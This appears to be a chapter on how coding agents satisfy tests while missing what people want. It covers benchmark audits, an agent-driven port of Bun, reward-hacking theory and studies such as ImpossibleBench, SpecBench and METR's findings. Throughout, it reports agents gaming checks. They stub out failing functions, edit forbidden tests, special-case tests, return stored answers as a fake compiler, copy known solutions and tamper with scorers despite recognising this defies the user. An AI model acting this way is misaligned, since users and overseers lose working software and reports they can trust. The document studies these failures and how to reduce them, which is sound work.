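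OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and keeping those that seemed fair. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the remaining tests were faulty. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every fault they found.

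They judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered functions the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary attributes all 82 to tests that reject correct solutions, though the detailed count also includes faults in the problem descriptions.

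A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, gives an example of a narrow test. The task, as described, is to produce diagrams that use the type information in a program. But the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is just the name the original programmer chose for a helper, so any solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

The example of wide tests comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three separate problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed the other two.

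Some models passed tests of this kind anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1, so its training data evidently included the project's later history. Passing a test that is too strict can therefore show that a model was trained on the original solution, and reveal very little about its ability to work one out.

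The 138 problems were not a random sample, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, the share of faulty problems would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The selection also affected which faults the audit could find. Models tend to solve problems with weak tests, or appear to, so those problems would rarely have reached the reviewers.

### Auditing SWE-bench Pro

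OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. The second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

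| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Codex agents that could run the code and tests, several times per task, then a researcher who made the final decision | Five trained engineers per task, who formed a view before using the filter's analysis |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 731 | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share where weak tests were the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

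OpenAI settles on an estimate of about 30%. It sorts the faults into tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out something the tests require, tests that check too little, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

The two reviews disagreed most over weak tests, where the engineers' share was more than double the agents'. A reviewer can spot a test that is too strict by looking at a failed attempt and asking whether it deserved to fail. A weak test leaves no failure to look at, so the reviewer has to think of behaviour that nobody checked. An agent asked to review its own tests will probably miss some of these gaps.

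Models can pass some of the tasks counted as "broken". By the engineers' figures, about 24.7% of the benchmark consists of tasks broken mainly for reasons other than weak tests. If models failed all of those, no score could exceed about 75%, yet the best was 80.3%. Some models must be guessing or remembering what the tests require. Others cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

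OpenAI has an interest here, since tests that reject correct code understate its models' ability. But it had built one of the benchmarks it criticised and endorsed the other, and weak tests inflate its models' scores.

Its explanation of the faults applies to any project. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm a particular change they already have in mind, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. The same is true of most tests in a person's own repository, so "make these tests pass" can be a stricter request than it seems, because the agent may have to reproduce decisions that nobody cares about.

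### A rich check: porting Bun

The check was far better in one of the largest jobs anyone has publicly given to coding agents. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and much else. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, had repeatedly caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes.

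Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May, with about 64 working at the peak. He estimates the work would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore has an interest in the result, but his account is unusually detailed.

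The request involved few new decisions. Sumner wanted the same program with the same architecture, as if someone had transpiled it, and planned to tidy up the result later. The Zig code therefore specified what Bun should do on any input, including inputs that no test covered. An agent that was unsure how a function should behave could read the original.

Bun's existing tests provided a separate check. The team had written them in TypeScript to test Bun from the outside, so they also worked on the Rust version. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests making almost 1.4 million comparisons. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three conditions for repeating the rewrite: an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how it will turn out. At Anthropic's public prices,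 this port would have cost about $165,000.

Neither the old code nor the tests specified everything. Rust's compiler needs information about how long each piece of data stays in use, which the Zig code mostly leaves implicit. Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its contents had to last, and other agents reviewed the answers. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

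When Sumner set agents the intermediate goal of getting every part of the program to compile, they took it literally and replaced functions that had errors with stubs, empty versions that do nothing. The code then compiled, which satisfied the check. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents that if a workaround needs a paragraph to defend it, the code is wrong. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

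At least two agents reviewed each change. They saw the code but not the author's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults that the compiler had not detected, such as code that released memory while a library was still using it.

The tests came last. When the whole suite first ran on the team's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and on 14 May all the tests passed on all six platforms. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that they were running before he merged the code.

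Even this suite had a test that was too strict. It gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and required a particular error, because the alternative had been a crash. The Rust version needs less memory for each level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

### What turned up after the merge

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

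In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the code inside its parentheses always runs. Rust release builds omit the corresponding `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One `debug_assert!` in Bun contained a step that the development server needed to reload changed files, so that step ran in debug builds but not in the release.

Another regression began as a placeholder. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64, where the Zig code used up to 2,048, and left a comment that the real value would come later. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. The placeholder also exposed an off-by-one error in a list index, which the agents had copied from the Zig code.

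Days after the merge, an outsider reported a function that could leave the program pointing at memory it had already released, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Rust programmers mark code as `unsafe` when they take over responsibility for memory from the compiler, but this function had no such mark, and the proposed fix was to add it. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) counts 36 security issues that the team patched in the week of the merge. That number doesn't show how many the translation caused, because a faithful port also carries over old flaws.

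Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to the argument from tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that, as he puts it, nobody reviewed. But Sumner did read much of the code himself, alongside the original, and also used reviewing agents. Kelley also has a stake in the dispute, since the port was a public rejection of his language.

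But the objection is partly right, and Sumner's own figures support it. Version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig release, so the test suite had not kept them out. The suite could only show that the new program matched the old one where somebody had written a test. That was good reason to believe the port had not made Bun much worse, but not that it was free of bugs. The team seems to have agreed, since after the merge it ran 11 rounds of security review and began continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, which led to about 15 further fixes.

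Use in production has gone well so far. Claude Code has run on the port since June. Prisma, a database company that offers hosting on Bun, found that the port behaved better than the stable release under the conditions that matter to its service, but added that the unsafe code still needs auditing. In *Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the first stable version, which came out on 20 August. By then, the team had added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. People with no connection to the port wrote those tests, so the tests are less likely to miss the same cases that the port does.

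A new feature has no older version to test against, but another part of the program may already produce the right answer. In the sales service, the report page shows the figures that the download should contain. A test could go through every month in the staging database, follow the download link as a manager, and compare the file with the page. Nobody would have to type in the expected figures, and code that works only for March would fail. But the page and the download both get their data from `load_sales`, so if that function drops refunds, both will be missing them and the test will still pass.

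## When the agent passes the check and misses the goal

Suppose the sales service has a test that compares the whole report page with a saved copy. The `/goal` condition for the download forbids changes to existing tests and requires the full suite to pass. Adding a download link changes the page and makes that test fail, so no honest solution can meet the condition. The agent could report the conflict, or it could make every test pass by hiding the link whenever a visit looks like that test.

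An agent might pass the check but miss the goal because it doesn't know what the person wants, or it might know and do so anyway. A more detailed description of the feature can help only in the first case. Theory explains why optimising an incomplete objective is dangerous, and experiments show how often agents game a check even when they have the information they need to avoid doing so.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

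*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective, called the proxy, includes only J of them (J < L). The person's utility rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the maximum or can get no closer to it.

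Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility and the limit on resources are

U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers can measure revenue and engagement most easily, so the proxy is A + B. The states below are invented to show the consequences, and no attribute can fall below zero.

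| State | A | B | C | D | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the proxy and the utility rise together because A and B are scarce. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility, and the last 0.14-point gain comes with a loss of two points of diversity and well-being.

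The machine won't stop while diversity (C) is above zero, because it can still raise its score by lowering C slightly and using the freed resources to increase A. For the same reason, whenever the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that, under two further conditions, continued optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. In the example, the minimum of zero limits the damage.

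One remedy in the paper is to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But in the example, C and D already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so A and B can't grow and utility stays at 16. A request that says "change nothing else" can likewise prevent the improvement along with the harm.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly. In the example, someone who checked at the midpoint could stop there with a utility of 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can keep increasing utility if the person chooses the most important attributes at each stage. The machine must also waste no resources and move slowly enough for the person to react.

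Software has similar trade-offs. An agent asked to speed up the report page can store each month's figures and show the stored copy. The page loads faster, but the figures may be out of date. If the check measures only speed, freshness is an omitted attribute.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

An incomplete proxy might still be safe if a higher score never meant a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Let π and π′ be two policies, meaning rules for how an agent behaves, and let J be the total reward an agent can expect from following one of them. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

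J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers, even though it ignores the kitchen.

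That second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, one possible policy is to always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time. This policy is worth 1.5 to the owner on average but scores 0.5 on the proxy. Always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the agent can choose any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist, as in the cleaning example.

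*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be, because it counts reversals that an agent would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, even if its owner would prefer that. They also stress that an agent will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy.

The rule of thumb given for the cleaning robot also suits a request. Leaving details out is fairly safe when the omitted details together matter no more than the least important stated detail. "Make `export_report` reachable" fails this test badly because it omits keeping the sales figures from clerks, which matters more than the download.

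### How training can teach the habit

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks with tests. The model attempts a task many times, a program runs the tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. If some attempts pass by an exploit, training reinforces the exploit along with the legitimate solutions.

As with weak tests in general, the effect should be strongest on hard tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model games the tests successfully in 2% of its attempts. On a task it solves honestly 60% of the time, about 3% of rewarded attempts are exploits (2 out of 62). On a task it solves honestly only 5% of the time, about 29% are exploits (2 out of 7).

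In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for this effect in finished models by building eight settings in which an unintended action would score well. In one, an agent has to complete a list of data-entry tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the scoring script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, an agent recording sales on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by logging sales that don't qualify.

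Two more settings use programming problems with one incorrect test. The remaining four include a customer-service agent that can withhold its feedback link from angry customers and an email assistant that can hide a message recommending a replacement for the assistant. Every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

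To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. Each pair consisted of a model and a version of it that had received further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The further-trained model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate of gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

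Part of this rise may come from greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the later models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. But the rise was much larger in coding, as one would expect if training on tests is partly responsible.

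Other work suggests that some models come to favour the score over the person. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model separate beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training progressed. (Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI.)

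The theory is a good reason to worry about training on incomplete tests, but it doesn't predict that a finished model will game an incomplete request. Unlike the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, or the Lego agent, a language model can use the ordinary meaning of a request. It also makes a limited number of attempts rather than searching every possible program. These differences could make gaming rare, so the next step is to measure how often it happens.

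### Tests that contradict the task

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent that passes a test has solved the task or gamed the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that no correct solution can pass. For example, if a function should return 2 on some input, a changed test might require 3. Because the agent is instructed to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, any pass proves a violation.

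ImpossibleBench changes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Each task has a one-off version, which alters a single expected answer, and a conflicting version, which adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, could see the tests and submit repeatedly, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, where the right score is zero. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 passed 49%. The researchers had already tuned the instructions for these runs to discourage gaming.

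The methods ranged from editing the tests, which the instructions forbade, to writing code that recognised a test and treated it specially. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while the OpenAI models used more varied methods. The agents gamed the tests more on tasks that were easier in their original form, which suggests that they weren't doing it just because the work was hard.

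An agent can also misunderstand the task. In one case, the agent had to stop using an outdated option in Django, but the test had been changed to require that this option take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as keeping older programs working. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model invented an excuse or had misunderstood the task. In many real projects, the tests are more up to date than the description, so an agent that trusts the test isn't always wrong.

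Every task in the benchmark is impossible, which isn't true of ordinary work. But OpenAI's audits found that many published coding tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, and the saved copy of the report page would also give an agent a check that conflicts with the goal. The 54% is best read as GPT-5's rate on tasks with such a conflict, under strict instructions. To estimate the share of all jobs that end this way, we would have to multiply that rate by the share of jobs that contain such a conflict.

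### Parts that pass and a whole that doesn't

Agents can also miss the goal without any contradiction in the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents a written specification and a set of visible tests for each of 30 programs. In the researchers' own versions, the programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine those features as a user would. The difference in pass rates is

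Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In roughly 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and held-out scores averaged about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which attempts to develop further. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

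Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in program size. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so the line predicts individual projects poorly.

The most blatant exploit came from an agent that had to write a C compiler. The agent collected the correct outputs of the visible test programs in a table, and its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

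Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the version with the higher visible score, which was the table. This is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues define, and it occurred with only two candidates.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups in separate pieces of code that didn't share information. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

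The gap measures how much a passing test suite overstates the quality of the program, whatever the cause, so Zhao and colleagues' term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", is too broad. Suppose an honest but imperfect agent gets each feature right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It will pass about 95% of tests that use one feature but only 81% of tests that use four, because 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, which is a gap of 14 points without any gaming.

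Adding more visible tests didn't reliably close the gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. More time didn't reliably help either, and the worst gaps often widened as the agents kept working.

An earlier study in the same paper shows this more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers then tested the results inside complete workloads. The gap between the success rates on the visible measure and in real use grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the person gained less and less as the agents kept optimising an incomplete measure.

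The paper also tests a large C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of the over 900 established test programs its developers used. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The established tests had checked only that valid programs worked.

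Tests for the sales service could easily have the same gap. They might confirm that every manager can download every month's data but never check that the service refuses a clerk.

### Knowing what the user wants

The failures in these experiments could often be misunderstandings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found cases that are hard to explain that way. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes o3 cheating on software and research tasks by interfering with the scoring program or finding the reference answer. When the researchers asked o3 whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" in ten out of ten attempts.

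On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions fit the user's intention. Its answers came after the event, so, like the PocketOS agent's explanation, they can't establish what caused the behaviour. But where o3 said its actions did not fit the user's intention, its answers show that it had enough information to recognise the problem when asked.

o3 gamed some tasks far more often than others. It gamed 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a large collection of tasks, but every run of one task in RE-Bench, a smaller collection. Overall, gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this is partly because the agent could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though its tasks may also have been harder and the surrounding software was different. People working on METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who gamed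 a task in a similar way.

METR then added different sentences to one task that o3 usually gamed and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces METR's counts of the runs in which the model's first response described a plan to game the score.

| Added to the request | Runs with a plan to game |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
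| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the sentences in the table came close to solving the problem for this model on this task. The results can't establish whether one sentence worked better than another, or whether asking for intended methods made matters worse, because with only 20 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%.

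### More recent figures

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure counts work the model didn't do, and the lower one counts as failures tasks it might have completed without cheating. According to Rogero, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model can do.

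Rogero collects other results from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. According to the audit, Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out in 63% of the successful solutions.

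This behavior appears less extreme in ordinary use. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, but severe cases in just under 2% of the transcripts.

These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be ranked. Hard benchmark tasks with a visible score give an agent much more opportunity and pressure to game the check than a small change to a web page. A person asking for a download link should worry less about the 80% than about whether their request contains a check the agent can't pass honestly.

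It is also unclear whether stronger models will game less. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, but in ImpossibleBench they generally gamed more, although the newer Claude models gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These results needn't conflict, because a stronger model builds better programs, which narrows the gap in SpecBench. ImpossibleBench can only be passed with an exploit, which a stronger model may be better at finding.

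### What a sentence in the request can change

The METR results support an argument against longer requests. If o3 could recognise that its plan went against the user's wishes, a more detailed description of those wishes would have added little. SpecBench also supports this argument, because its specifications already stated that users would combine the features, and the agents still built features that didn't work together.

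ImpossibleBench provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Zhong and colleagues gave agents programming puzzles whose tests conflicted with the specification, and compared four sets of instructions, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the next dropped the part about passing. GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85% of the tasks under both. The strictest told the agent to look for tests that contradicted the specification and, if it found one, to stop and explain the fault rather than shape the code to pass. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%.

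The strictest version tells the agent what to do when two instructions conflict and that stopping with an explanation is acceptable, but it adds no detail about what the function should do. The loosest version included neither instruction, and it asked for two incompatible things without saying which mattered more. METR's argument is therefore right about details of the feature but wrong if it covers every sentence a person might add.

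Prompt wording had much less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting version, GPT-5's gaming rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 55% and 50%. In these runs the agent had been told to stop, but the harness kept returning its failed submissions and prompting it to continue.

The researchers then gave agents a phrase they could submit to ask for human help, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Permission to stop seems to work better when the harness lets the agent end the run. Across all the models, repeated submissions with feedback had raised the average gaming rate from 33% to 38%, while adding only three percentage points to the pass rate on the original tasks.

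The way out helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. That model mostly edited tests, so making the test files read-only worked better. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero for the models tested, but agents did worse on the original tasks because they had less information.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that an option to skip or abandon an impossible task greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their rates. The option worked best in the data-entry setting, where the agent could skip the empty task and finish the rest. There, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Gaming fell less in the programming settings.

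The researchers also tried forbidding the exact exploit available in each setting. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming settings. A real user would probably gain less, because the researchers knew which exploit to forbid. The METR sentences named no particular exploit, which may be one reason they had so little effect.

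Asking an agent to review its own work for gaming is less dependable. In the study of graphics programs, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their attempts whenever the visible score improved. The share of results that improved this score without improving real use fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a second set of tasks it rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

An agent that is allowed to stop and explain the problem may give up on work it could have finished. Suppose 50 jobs in 1,000 contain a test that contradicts the request, and GPT-5's rates apply. Allowing the agent to stop would cut the number of gamed passes from about 27 to about 5. If it also made the agent abandon 1% of the other 950 jobs, the person would have about 10 more unfinished jobs. That is probably a good trade, because the person can see when the agent has stopped, while a gamed pass looks like success. Zhong and colleagues report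 only a relatively small loss on the original tasks.

The condition for the sales service gives the agent a way out if a login fails or it reaches 20 turns, but none if an existing test is wrong. Two more sentences would supply one:

"If an existing test conflicts with this request, don't change the test, and don't write code just to pass it. Stop and tell me which test conflicts and why."

The condition also should not require the full test suite to pass in every case. Otherwise, it contradicts the person's instruction allowing an honest report, and the goal command may keep sending the agent back to work. A better condition is "every test passes, or you have shown me each test that conflicts with the request". Once the person knows about the conflict, replacing the saved copy of the report page takes a minute.

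## How much detail helps, and what a formal specification adds

The request for the sales service began as a few words, and its `/goal` condition is now well over a hundred words long. Each addition closed a particular gap. More text may not help, though, because a detail can exclude results the person wanted, go out of date, or make the agent more likely to miss another rule.

### Three requests in a bug hunt

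The security firm Trail of Bits has tried requests at very different levels of detail in Patch the Planet, its joint project with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (July 2026) describes how its engineers used Codex's goal command to look for variants of a known bug (other bugs with a similar cause).

Codex found no variants of the known bug when the engineers gave it the exact root cause, but it found numerous bugs when they cut this down to one sentence about the class of bug. They reported nine, and the maintainers have already fixed three. One of the worst goals in the project was "find bugs in [X]". The goal had no end point, so the agent kept running and producing bugs that made no practical difference.

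The longer description accurately stated the exact root cause of a bug the engineers already had. A variant of that bug differs in some details, and the description was too specific to allow for them.

The firm advises defining the outcome precisely and saying almost nothing about how to reach it. An engineer who wants Codex to use fuzzing should say so, but not whether to extend the existing test harness or build a new one, because either instruction could rule out the better option.

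A precise outcome can still take many words to state. An engineer wanted Codex to look for a critical flaw in a client library for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. The engineer wrote about 30 words and asked Codex to turn them into a goal. The resulting goal was about 170 words long and stated what the attacker could control, which findings to reject, what proof to supply, and that the run should stop after one critical flaw. It also listed the kinds of code to examine first, so even the firm's own example prescribes part of the method.

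Codex did poorly when one goal asked for two outcomes. When the engineers asked it to find bugs in zlib, a compression library, and also cover the code broadly, it did one far better than the other. They got much better results by having Codex pick the five most promising parts of the code, then running a separate session on each and one open-ended session on the rest. Asking Codex to read an entire codebase didn't reliably work, so the firm built a tool that records which lines it has read.

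These observations don't come from a controlled experiment. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often it ran each version, its engineers are security experts, and its partner in the project sells the tool. A bug hunt is also unusual because any new bug counts as a success, whereas a person who asks for a download link wants one specific result. For ordinary requests, leaving the method open is good advice only if the request also protects whatever the agent must not touch.

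### Wording and the difficulty of the job

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, August 2026), a much larger study, examined whether the wording of a request predicts success. It analysed 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had attempted each task about five times on average. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and never solved 32.5%.

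The researchers described each task with 54 measurements. Some concern the reference fix, such as how many lines it deletes and how scattered its edits are. Others concern the repository, such as its number of files, or the wording of the request, including its length, its pronouns per sentence and how deeply its clauses nest. They then trained a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve the task at least once.

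They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measurements used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Reference fix | 0.846 |
| Reference fix and repository | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

Once the prediction accounts for the fix and the repository, wording adds only 0.002. Wording had more influence on the predictions for tasks of medium difficulty, where at least one measure of it was among the five most influential factors for 70.3% of tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. This is plausible because clumsy wording rarely stops an agent from completing a trivial task, and an agent can't complete a task beyond its ability however clearly the request is worded.

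The study measured the grammar of requests, which can't reveal a missing requirement, so it doesn't show that content is unimportant. "Make `export_report` reachable" would look perfectly clear by these measures because it has one clause and no pronouns. Content does matter, since ambiguous goals cut success by about two-thirds in *AM-Bench*. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that they measured conditions for ambiguity, not ambiguity itself. They also studied only one agent, mostly on Python projects.

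Polishing the wording of a request probably achieves little. Splitting up a job that needs scattered edits might achieve more, although the study didn't test this.

### What standing instructions change

People often put detail in a standing file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to avoid repeating it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, found that almost every set of agent instructions contains rules. The most common specific subjects are verifying work before declaring it done (49.7% of repositories with instructions) and writing tests (48.2%).

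Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents resolve real issues. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from an established benchmark and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the generated files increased costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

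The files did change how the agents worked. The agents used `uv`, a Python packaging tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the cost. But overviews of the codebase, which most files included, didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

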